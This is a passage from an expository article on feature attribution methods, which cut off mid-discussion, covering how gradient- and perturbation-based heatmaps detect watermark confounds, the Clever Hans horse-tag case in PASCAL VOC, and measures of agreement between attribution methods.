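# Agreement between feature attribution methods on models trained with confounds

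## Attribution methods, confounds and reliance

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a trained machine-learning model. The parts are pixels or patches of pixels in a photograph, and words in a text. Users usually see the scores as a heatmap over the input. People often use these methods to detect models that base their answers on something irrelevant to the task.

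A watermark can become a confound in a set of dog and cat pictures if many of the dog pictures, but few of the cat pictures, came from a photographer who stamps a translucent watermark on her work. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a confound in *Feature salience*. They used 4,800 pictures of each animal and put the same watermark in the same place on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. A classifier can then get 80% of the pictures right from the watermark alone.

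To find out whether the trained classifier uses the watermark, a user has to check whether the heatmap highlights it. Accuracy on held-out pictures from the same collection does not help, because the watermark is mostly on dogs there too and using it raises the measured accuracy. The user cannot tell from the network's weights either.

The many methods that produce such heatmaps fall roughly into two families. Gradient-based methods use derivatives or a backward pass through the network. Perturbation-based methods alter or remove parts of the input and record how the output changes. If a heatmap from each family marks the watermark, whether one confirms the other depends on what the methods compute.

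### Gradient-based methods

Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the methods into one notation in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. An input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is a list of $d$ numbers, called features. The model's score for one class, such as "dog", is $f(x)$, usually taken before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. An attribution $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ gives each feature a number, positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Most methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of the features, often an all-black image.

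The simplest method is Gradient:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ changes a little. Heatmaps often show its absolute value, which hides the direction of the effect.

Gradient×Input multiplies that rate by the value of the feature:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient×Input estimates how much a feature contributes compared with a value of zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts capital after ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. Gradient gives 1.05 and 10 whatever the sums invested. For someone with 100,000 in the first investment and 1,000 in the second, Gradient×Input gives 105,000 and 10,000, which reverses the ranking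 of the two investments. Both methods are correct about the model. Gradient measures sensitivity, so Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, separate it from methods that try to divide up the prediction.

Integrated Gradients averages the derivative over a straight path from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

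The Integrated Gradients score reflects how the output responds along the whole path from an empty baseline to the actual image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because a derivative at a single point can miss a feature that matters. Their example is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat, so at $x = 2$ Gradient gives the feature zero, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives it 1. In general, Integrated Gradients attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline, a property called completeness.

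Four more methods of this family are easier to describe in words:

- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the results, which removes much of the speckle from the heatmap.
- Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, where a stack of coarse maps records which patterns occur in which part of the picture. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part. The result picks out regions, too coarse to separate single pixels.
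- Deconvolution runs the score backward through the network much as an ordinary gradient computation does, but it changes the rule at each ReLU so as to suppress negative signals.
- Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts from the class score at the output and distributes it backward one layer at a time, in proportion to what each lower unit contributed to the unit above it. Its variants differ in the rule for sharing. LRP-ε adds a small constant to a denominator that might otherwise come close to zero, and LRP-αβ gives positive and negative contributions different weights.

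### Perturbation-based methods

One-at-a-time occlusion sets a single feature to its baseline value, here zero, and records the drop in the score:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = 0]})$$

In images, the feature is usually a patch, because removing one pixel rarely changes the model's output. The patch size affects the result. Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of several sizes over the same photograph, and only the larger squares produced a heatmap that concentrated on the main subject.

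Occlusion removes each feature while everything else stays in place. If two features can stand in for one another, neither removal does much, and both look unimportant. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, deals with this by averaging over all the contexts in which a feature could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

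Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ ranges over the subsets that exclude feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the features.

A network needs a value for every input, so we have to define what it means for only some features to be "present". The missing features can be filled with baseline values or with values from other data. The usual shortcut is to treat the features as independent of each other, but then the model may be scoring an image made by putting half of one picture into another.

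The sum also has a term for every subset, $2^{d}$ evaluations in all, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a weighted linear regression has the same solution. Their KernelSHAP draws masks $z$, lists of ones and zeros that mark each feature as present or absent, and finds the $\phi$ that minimise

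$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(v(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i} \phi_i z_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features present and the two extreme masks, all absent and all present, enter as exact constraints. The weights are largest for masks that leave almost nothing or almost everything in place. Over all masks the regression returns the exact Shapley values, and over a sample of them it returns an estimate. KernelSHAP is one estimator among several: *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also lists direct sampling of feature combinations and faster versions for particular types of model.

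LIME is the older relative of KernelSHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model $g$ to the behaviour of $f$ around one input:

$$\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The attributions are the coefficients of the simple model, which is normally linear. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ decreases as the altered input gets further from the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of features with a non-zero coefficient. LIME alters text by removing words and images by greying out superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels treated as one feature. Comparing LIME with a pixel-level gradient map therefore requires putting both in a common unit first.

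### Where the families overlap

The division into two families is less clean than the names suggest. Ancona and colleagues rewrite occlusion as

$$f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = 0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x_{[x_i = \alpha x_i]})}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

which is a feature's value times an average gradient. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline has the same form. The only difference is the path: Integrated Gradients fades in the whole picture at once, and occlusion fades in one feature while the others stay at full strength. The same authors prove that LRP-ε equals Gradient×Input in networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, so two methods with quite different stories behind them can print the same heatmap.

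GradientSHAP crosses the line openly. It draws many baselines $x'$ from the data and a random point on the path from each baseline to the input, and averages:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Each term is a gradient, but the terms are meant to divide the difference between this prediction and the average prediction among the features, as Shapley values do. The result may differ from the Shapley values when features interact.

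In a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ with a zero baseline, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all give $w_i x_i$. Only plain Gradient differs, giving $w_i$. A gradient-based and a perturbation-based heatmap may therefore match because of how the methods are defined, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements. How much weaker depends on how far the model is from linear and whether the two methods use the same baseline.

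### What a watermark can be to a model

The same watermark can play several parts, and the literature on attribution has often run them together.

A feature is a confound if it correlates with the label only because something else causes both. In the invented case above, the photographer's choice of subject determines both what is in the picture and whether it has a watermark. In causal analysis, the confounder is the common cause, here the photographer, but machine-learning papers often use the word for the visible feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends the causal usage and prefers "shortcut" for a model's use of the feature. In the experiments on attribution, "confound" nearly always means the feature itself, here the watermark.

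Informativeness is the statistical association between a feature and the label in the data, regardless of how a model uses the feature. When 80% of dog images and 20% of cat images have watermarks, and the classes are the same size, a watermark raises the probability that an image shows a dog from 50% to 80%. Clark and colleagues also made a balanced dataset with watermarks on half of each class, where a watermark leaves that probability at 50%.

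A watermark that carries no information about the label by itself can still help a model classify images. Where the translucent watermark covers an animal, each pixel mixes fur with watermark. A model that detects the watermark in the surrounding background can subtract it and recover the fur. The watermark is then a suppressor, meaning that it helps the model remove noise from informative features, and the best possible model may have to use it.

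Salience depends only on the image. A watermark that brightens its area and has sharp edges is salient, and an edge-detection filter will find it without using a classifier. Many attribution formulas multiply by the pixel value, so a bright pixel can get a high score partly because it is bright.

A model's reliance on a feature is the change in the model's output or accuracy when someone inserts the feature, removes it, or breaks its link with the label. Reliance is a property of the trained model, and the heatmap is supposed to show it.

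### Testing reliance directly

When the user already suspects the watermark, no heatmap is necessary. One test takes a clean picture $x^-$, makes a copy $x^+$ with the watermark added, and compares the scores:

$$f(x^+) - f(x^-)$$

The two pictures are identical except for the watermark, so the difference is the watermark's effect on that prediction. A classifier that treats the watermark as a sign of a dog should give a positive difference for both cats and dogs. This measurement is occlusion with the whole watermark as one feature and the clean picture as the baseline. It is therefore closer to what perturbation-based methods compute than to what gradient-based methods compute, so an experiment that uses it to rank the two may favor perturbation-based methods.

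The other test changes the collection of pictures rather than single pictures. Clark and colleagues trained classifiers on three collections and tested each classifier on all three. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random dog picture gets a higher dog score than a random cat picture. Guessing gives 50 on the scale below. Each figure is a mean over five training runs on each of five splits of the data.

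| Training pictures | Tested with watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Watermark on half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The classifier trained on the confounded set scores highest on images like those in its training set, but its score drops 13 points when the watermark no longer correlates with the class. The score of the classifier trained on the balanced set barely changes. This difference is good evidence that the confounded classifier learned to use the watermark to predict the class.

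The model's AUROC falls less, by 6 points, when no picture has a watermark. This is probably because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Removing all the watermarks takes the same cue from every picture and leaves the order mostly unchanged, whereas scattering watermarks over both classes raises the scores of some cats above those of some dogs.

The classifier trained without watermarks (bottom row) also does worse on watermarked pictures, by up to 5 points, although it had no chance to learn a link between watermark and class. The watermark may cover something useful, or it may be unfamiliar to the classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same concern about altered images in general, noting that a score can drop because the image no longer resembles the training data. So a change in output after a watermark is inserted shows that the watermark affects the model, but showing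 that the model learned it as a shortcut requires a comparison such as the one with the balanced classifier.

The approach also applies to features other than watermarks. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes two audio studies. One tested voice-spoofing detectors by adding and removing suspicious artefacts, and the other tested music classifiers by applying slight equalisation, which should not change the correct answer. Researchers often can't run such tests because they don't know what to alter.

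Attribution methods are meant to fill this gap, and in some cases they seem to. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This example is persuasive, as is the better-known one in which LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, but the evidence in both is a highlighted feature and an association in the data. That evidence includes no intervention on the model, and it doesn't show that the method would not have highlighted the feature if the model had ignored it.

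### Three questions

Three questions are at stake in such a story, and they can have different answers for the same watermark.

One can check whether the methods agree with each other by comparing their heatmaps, without examining the data or the model's behaviour under intervention.

Attributions can be checked against what the model does by comparing them with the model's reliance, measured with either the paired images or the changed test set.

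*Does the feature carry information about the label?* The data settle this before anyone trains a model.

A model can rely on the watermark even when it is uninformative about the class, for example if it appears on half of each class and the model uses it to correct for its effect on the fur pixels. The watermark can also be informative in the data at hand when the model has learned nothing from it, for example if it appears on 80% of the dogs but the classifier was trained on images without watermarks. If every attribution method gives high scores to bright regions, the methods will agree on a bright watermark in both cases, and would do so even for a model that ignored it.

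People also disagree about which standard an attribution ought to meet. Clark and colleagues favour informativeness. Following earlier work by Wilming and others, they hold that a feature with no statistical association with the label should not count as important, because a user looking for confounds will otherwise investigate harmless features. A heatmap that marks a suppressor is wrong by that standard, but it is right for a user who wants to know what the model computes, because the model uses the suppressor and would do worse without it.

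## The watermark on horse photographs

Attribution methods became known as a way to find confounds through a case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Its labels record which of 20 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, appear in each photograph. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that about a fifth of the horse photographs have a copyright tag at the bottom or in the bottom left corner, and that a classifier that scored well on horses was using the tag. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add that the photographs came from Flickr and that neither the benchmark's organisers nor its competitors noticed the tags for many years.

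The "Clever Hans" of the title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reacting to the person who asked the questions. The name now refers to any model that gets the right answer from the wrong cue.

### Two classifiers with the same score on horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a deep network and an older design, the Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier describes small patches of a grey-scale copy of the photograph by their edges, summarises how those descriptions differ from 256 typical ones, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Because it does this for the whole photograph and again for seven parts of it, a mark that always sits in the same corner has its own numbers in the summary, which the linear classifier can weight heavily. The deep network was first trained to classify the much larger ImageNet collection, which includes zebras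 and sorrel horses, and then trained on PASCAL VOC.

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had already measured the average precision of both classifiers. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the photographs that contain an object above those that don't. Over all 20 classes, the Fisher vector classifier averaged 59.99% and the deep network 72.12%, and on sheep they were 24 points apart. On horses they were only 1.15 points apart, at 80.45% and 81.60%, but these scores don't show why.

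In the LRP heatmaps for a tagged photograph of a horse and rider, the relevance (the term for LRP scores) lies mostly on the tag for the Fisher vector classifier and on the horse and rider for the deep network. Averaged over many horse photographs, the relevance collects at the bottom and in the bottom left corner for the Fisher vector classifier, and around the centre for the deep network.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also put a number on the role of the surroundings, using the boxes that annotators had drawn around each object:

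$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q \in P_{\text{out}}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p \in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}$$

Here $R$ is the relevance of a pixel, and $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ are the pixels with positive relevance outside and inside the boxes. The ratio was much higher for the Fisher vector classifier than for the deep network on most classes. A high ratio is a reason to look at the surroundings, but it doesn't identify a confound, because it counts relevance on grass, hurdles and tags alike.

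### Removing the tag and adding it

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited photographs to test whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph that the classifier had recognised, it no longer detected a horse. The same edit left the deep network's output virtually unchanged. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, in which the Fisher vector classifier detected no horse. When they added the tag, it classified the car as a horse.

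The car test is the more convincing of the two. Removing a tag might lower the score only because the retouched patch looks unnatural, but that would not explain why adding a tag makes the model classify a car as a horse.

Lapuschkin and colleagues report these results as changed decisions and do not say in their text how much the scores changed. A small change can reverse a decision if the score was already close to the threshold. The edits therefore show that the tag affects the output in the expected direction, but not how much of the score depends on it.

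The results from edited photographs come from only a few pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared unedited photographs across the whole test set. They split the horse photographs by whether they had the tag and measured recall, the share of horse photographs that each classifier found. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher with the tag, while the deep network's was about the same either way. This comparison alone is weaker evidence than an edit, because the tagged photographs came from one horse-themed website and may be easier to classify for other reasons. The deep network's steady recall makes that less likely.

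Four fifths of the horse photographs have no watermark, so the watermark cannot account for most of the classifier's 80% average precision. Samek and Müller's summary, that the classifier recognised horses by the watermark, is too strong, because it recognised only some of them that way.

The heatmaps showed the researchers where to look in a collection that nobody had checked photograph by photograph. A search of the collection then showed that the tag was informative about the label, and the edits showed that the classifier relied on the tag. Samek and Müller argue that in the extreme case an explanation can expose such misbehaviour from a single test image. A single heatmap can raise the suspicion, but here the edits were needed to confirm it.

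Lapuschkin and colleagues also observe that when they removed the tag, the relevance in that corner vanished and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. This adds little, because any method that marks lettering would stop marking the corner once the lettering was gone.

### Clustering many heatmaps

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups. They shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 × 20 and link two heatmaps, $w_{ij} = 1$, if either is among the $k$ most similar to the other, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of heatmaps. From the links they form the matrix

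$$L = D - W$$

where $W$ holds the links and $D$ has the number of links of each heatmap, $d_i$, on its diagonal.

The eigenvalues of $L$ show how many groups there are. Suppose a set $C$ of heatmaps has no links to the rest, and let $v$ be the vector with 1 for each heatmap in $C$ and 0 for all others. For a heatmap $i$ in $C$,

$$(Lv)_i = d_i - \sum_{j \in C} w_{ij} = 0$$

because all its links stay inside $C$. For a heatmap outside $C$ the result is also 0, since it has no links into $C$. Each separate group thus adds one eigenvalue of zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which makes these eigenvalues small instead of zero, and the number of groups then appears as a jump from one eigenvalue to the next. (In practice the researchers used a normalised version of $L$, so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

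For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the analysis gave four groups:

- relevance on a horse and rider
- relevance on a tag in upright photographs
- relevance on hurdles and other equipment of horse riding
- relevance on a tag in wide photographs

When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the same procedure to the photographs themselves, or to the deep network's heatmaps, they found only one group. Visual similarity alone therefore doesn't separate the tagged photographs from the rest.

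The paper calls the groups of heatmaps "strategies", which goes a little beyond what the procedure measures, because it compares only where the relevance falls. Heatmaps that highlight the tag probably form two groups because the tag's position in the grid depends on the shape of the photograph, although using the tag is arguably one strategy. A person still has to look at each group and work out what its heatmaps have in common.

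The researchers then used SpRAy to find a confound in the deep network that nobody had found by inspecting heatmaps. The network needs square inputs, so they had filled the empty space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. In aeroplane photographs this often produces plain strips of sky, and in one group of aeroplane heatmaps much of the relevance lay on those strips.

The researchers tested this by changing the filling. In aeroplane photographs, random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, and uniform sky blue lowered it much less. In photographs without aeroplanes, a uniform filling of a suitable colour raised the score. The increase was larger in the roughly 3,800 wide photographs, which have their strips above and below, than in the roughly 900 upright ones, which have them at the sides. The heatmaps had also shown more relevance at the top and bottom.

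This is a better check on LRP than the horse case because the results are averages over many photographs and the heatmaps matched the intervention in a detail the researchers could have got wrong. A plain strip of sky also has few edges, so a method wouldn't obviously mark it just because it stands out.

### Other attribution methods on the same models

The horse case provides almost no evidence on whether attribution methods agree, because Lapuschkin and colleagues report only LRP heatmaps for the two horse classifiers. They did compare LRP with Gradient, but on a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. LRP highlighted the ball and, later in training, the tunnel the network had learned to dig through the wall. The gradient was largest around the ball and did not respond to the tunnel.

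Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that LRP gives the clearer picture. But by their own account, the gradient marks where the ball would have to be to change the output most. The gradient therefore measures sensitivity, and its disagreement with LRP doesn't show that either map is wrong.

Bach and colleagues had earlier tested LRP on the Fisher vector classifier by replacing image regions with random content, starting with the regions LRP scored highest. The classifier's output fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order, which shows that the LRP scores carry some information about the model. However, random order is an easy standard to beat, and the check doesn't test the tag specifically.

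Removing the tag is a form of occlusion, so in that sense LRP, a backward-pass method, agreed with a perturbation test about the horse photograph. But they agreed only about the tag, which LRP had already selected. Occluding each region in turn would have shown whether the tag affected the classifier's output more than the hurdles or the horse did.

### Repeats on new models

Two later studies returned to the horse photographs. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained a new deep network on PASCAL VOC 2007 and examined how far its heatmaps depend on uncertainty about the network's weights. Their method, Bayesian LRP, switches off random parts of the network, computes an LRP heatmap, and repeats this many times, which gives each pixel a range of scores. A pixel whose score is positive at the 5th percentile is positive in about 95% of the heatmaps.

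In Bykov and colleagues' example, the watermark kept a positive score at the 5th percentile, which shows that the LRP result is stable. They take this as confirmation that their network uses the watermark, but if LRP tended to mark lettering whether or not a network relied on it, that tendency would appear in every sampled heatmap and at any percentile. They report no test in which they removed the watermark. Such a test would have been especially useful because the deep network in the original study had ignored the watermark.

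*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) used a different kind of model, which learns what ordinary images look like and gives a high score to anything unusual. The researchers treated ImageNet pictures as ordinary and horses as the anomaly. The model outputs a coarse grid of non-negative numbers, one for each region of the image, and the anomaly score is their sum. The heatmap is an enlarged version of this grid. In some photographs the values were high on the watermark and low elsewhere, and in others they were high on bars, grids and fences.

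This avoids some of the doubt about LRP, because the numbers in the grid add up to the model's score. A high value around the watermark is part of the output and needs no separate attribution method. The grid doesn't show what value the same region would have without the watermark. A removal test would measure that, but Liznerski and colleagues do not report one for the horses. They also left out LIME because it performed poorly on anomaly detection, so their study adds no comparison with perturbation-based methods.

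Both studies trained new models, so neither can confirm what the original Fisher vector classifier did. They do make it more plausible that many kinds of model can easily learn to use the tag as a cue.

### The missing control model

In the original case, the tag helped predict the label, the Fisher vector classifier relied on it, and it was the kind of lettering that tends to stand out from its background. A method that responded to any one of these properties would have marked the tag. The heatmap correctly marked something the classifier relied on, but this case can't establish that it did so because of what the classifier had learned.

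The deep network comes closest to a control. It saw the same photograph and did not rely on the tag, and LRP did not mark the tag. This is some evidence that LRP responds to the model and not only to the picture. But the two heatmaps differ in more than the model's reliance:

- Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP-αβ for the deep network and mainly LRP-ε for the Fisher vector classifier, with an extra rule that spreads each score evenly over a patch of pixels.
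- The deep network received smaller images, 256 pixels along the longest side instead of up to 480, and cropping to the central 227 pixels may have cut into a tag in the corner.
- Its PASCAL VOC training pictures came from the 2012 edition of the collection, where the tag may have been more or less common.

A proper control would be a second Fisher vector classifier, trained in the same way on photographs in which the tag is equally common in every class. Researchers could edit photographs to confirm that this classifier does not treat the tag as a sign of a horse, then run the same version of LRP on the same tagged photographs. If the relevance still lay on the tag, the original heatmap would be poor evidence of a learned shortcut, even though the shortcut was real. The edits to the horse and car pictures can't replace this comparison because they change the photographs but not the model.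 Clark and colleagues included control models of this kind in their experiment with cats and dogs.

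## Measuring agreement on ordinary models

In the horse photographs, one heatmap clearly marked the tag and the other marked the horse. Most pairs of heatmaps differ less clearly, so researchers need a numerical measure of their agreement. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) proposed six such measures and used them to compare attribution methods on ordinary models, meaning models without a deliberately planted confound.

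### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at American technology and finance companies. 22 of them said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists considered two methods to disagree if they had different top features, ordered the top features differently, or gave a top feature opposite signs. Many also compared particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision, and expected the methods to agree on which mattered more.

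All but one of the 25 thought it pointless to compare the scores themselves. A score of 0.3 from LIME doesn't mean the same as 0.3 from SHAP, so the six measures use only ranks and signs.

Suppose methods $a$ and $b$ both score the features of one input. Rank the features by absolute score, so that $r_a(i) = 1$ for the feature with the largest score under method $a$, and let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the sets of the top $k$ features. Four of the measures compare these sets:

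- Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ that the two methods have in common, $|T_a \cap T_b| / k$.
- Rank agreement counts a common feature only if it has the same rank under both methods.
- Sign agreement counts a common feature only if its score has the same sign under both methods.
- Signed rank agreement counts a common feature only if both its rank and its sign match.

The last two measures work on any set of $n$ features that the user chooses, including all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which without ties is

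$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_{i} \big(r_a(i) - r_b(i)\big)^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Rank correlation is 1 when two methods rank the features in the same order and −1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

Suppose a picture of a dog is divided into six regions, one of which, W, contains the watermark. Method $a$ ranks the regions W A B C D E, and method $b$ ranks them A W C B D E. W has a positive score under method $a$ and a negative one under method $b$, and all other scores are positive. With $k = 3$, the top regions are W, A and B for method $a$ and A, W and C for method $b$.

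| Measure | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 2/3 | W and A are in both top threes |
| Rank agreement | 0 | no region in the top three keeps its rank |
| Sign agreement | 1/3 | of W and A, only A keeps its sign |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | no region keeps its rank |
| Rank correlation | 0.89 | four regions move by one place, so $\rho = 1 - 24/210$ |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.87 | 13 of 15 pairs keep their order |

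Both heatmaps rank the watermark first or second, so someone looking for confounds would check it after seeing either one. Rank agreement is still 0, because it penalises a swap between neighbours as much as a fall from first place to last. Feature agreement here depends heavily on $k$. It is 0 for $k = 1$, 1 for $k = 2$, 2/3 for $k = 3$ and 1 for $k = 4$.

The methods disagree more seriously about the sign of W. The watermark raised the dog score under method $a$ and lowered it under method $b$. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement don't detect this because they rank features by absolute score.

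LIME and KernelSHAP usually draw a random sample of altered inputs, so each method's scores also vary somewhat from run to run. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, a 2026 comparison of SHAP and LIME, runs each method with different random seeds and counts a change in the scores as large only if it exceeds 95% of the differences between seeds. Krishna and colleagues instead increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, so random sampling probably explains little of the disagreement they found.

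### Measuring agreement about one region

A high correlation over the whole image can hide a complete disagreement about the confound. Take 100 features, and suppose that two methods put them in the same order except that the watermark is first for one method and last for the other. The watermark moves 99 places, and each of the other 99 features moves one place, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(99^2 + 99)}{100\,(100^2 - 1)} = 0.94$$

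Pairwise rank agreement is even higher, at 0.98. A user who saw only these numbers would conclude that the methods agree, even though they disagree as much as possible about the feature the user cares about.

How well the disagreement hides depends on the size of the watermark. If a watermark that covers a share $p$ of the pixels moves as a block from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and there are many pixels, the correlation is about

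$$\rho \approx 1 - 6p(1 - p)$$

The correlation is again 0.94 when the watermark covers 1% of the image. The watermark that Clark and colleagues used covers 12.1% of the image (1,983 of 128 × 128 pixels), and moving it from the top to the bottom of the ranking would lower the correlation to 0.36. A user would notice a problem but could not tell from the correlation that the watermark caused it. Two methods that both rank the watermark first can also have a correlation near zero if they order the background pixels differently.

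When the experimenter knows where the watermark is, it makes more sense to measure the scores there directly. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, use the share of the total absolute attribution that falls inside a region $R$:

$$\text{Attr\%}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

Dividing by the total removes the difference in scale between methods, so their Attr% values can be compared even though their raw scores cannot. However, Attr% depends heavily on the size of the region. If the scores are spread evenly over the heatmap, Attr% equals the region's share of the image, and if the region covers the whole image, Attr% is always 100%. Zhou and colleagues therefore plot Attr% against the region's share.

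Clark and colleagues build the correction for size into their measure. Their relative importance on the watermark, RIW, divides the mean absolute score of a watermark pixel by the mean absolute score of a pixel anywhere in the image. If the watermark has $D_w$ of the image's $D$ pixels, then

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i \in W} |\phi_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}, \qquad \text{Attr\%}(W) = \text{RIW} \times \frac{D_w}{D}$$

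An RIW of 1 means that watermark pixels have the same average score as the image as a whole, and an RIW of 2 means that their average is twice as high. For the watermark in Clark and colleagues' pictures, these values correspond to an Attr% of 12.1% and 24.2%, so at an RIW of 2, about three quarters of the attribution still lies outside the watermark. RIW is highest when all the attribution falls on the watermark, and this maximum is 8.3 for their watermark but 100 for one that covers 1% of the image. This difference matters when comparing RIW between experiments with watermarks of different sizes.

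Two methods agree about the watermark in this sense if they give it a similar Attr% or RIW on the same picture. But both measures use absolute scores, so they would miss the opposite signs in the example with six regions. Both also require the experimenter to know which region to measure, and experimenters rarely know this for an ordinary model.

### Six methods on tables, text and photographs

Krishna and colleagues compared two perturbation-based methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, with four gradient-based methods: Gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used four datasets:

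- COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. The label is the risk group that a commercial scoring system of the same name assigned to the defendant.
- German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants, labelled as high or low credit risk.
- AG News has 127,600 sentences from news articles on four topics.
- For images, they took a network already trained on ImageNet and applied the methods to its predictions for 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012.

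They trained four models on each of the two tables: a logistic regression, a neural network and two models made of decision trees. The gradient-based methods do not work on decision trees, so the two families of methods can be compared only on the logistic regression and the neural network.

#### Tables

The clearest pattern in the tables is among the gradient-based methods. Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with each method in the second. This held for every measure, every $k$ and both kinds of model. The split matches the difference between methods that measure sensitivity and methods that divide up the prediction, so methods in the same family don't necessarily agree.

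For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants. With only seven features, a few swaps in rank are enough to make a correlation negative, but for those defendants one method's ranking was still closer to the reverse of the other's than to the same order.

The other measures are harder to interpret with so few features. Krishna and colleagues used $k = 5$ for COMPAS. Two sets of five out of seven features must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71. Random rankings would average 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement but only 0.14 on rank agreement. Krishna and colleagues found somewhat higher values on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures, and at least part of this gap arises because random rankings also score higher on those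 two.

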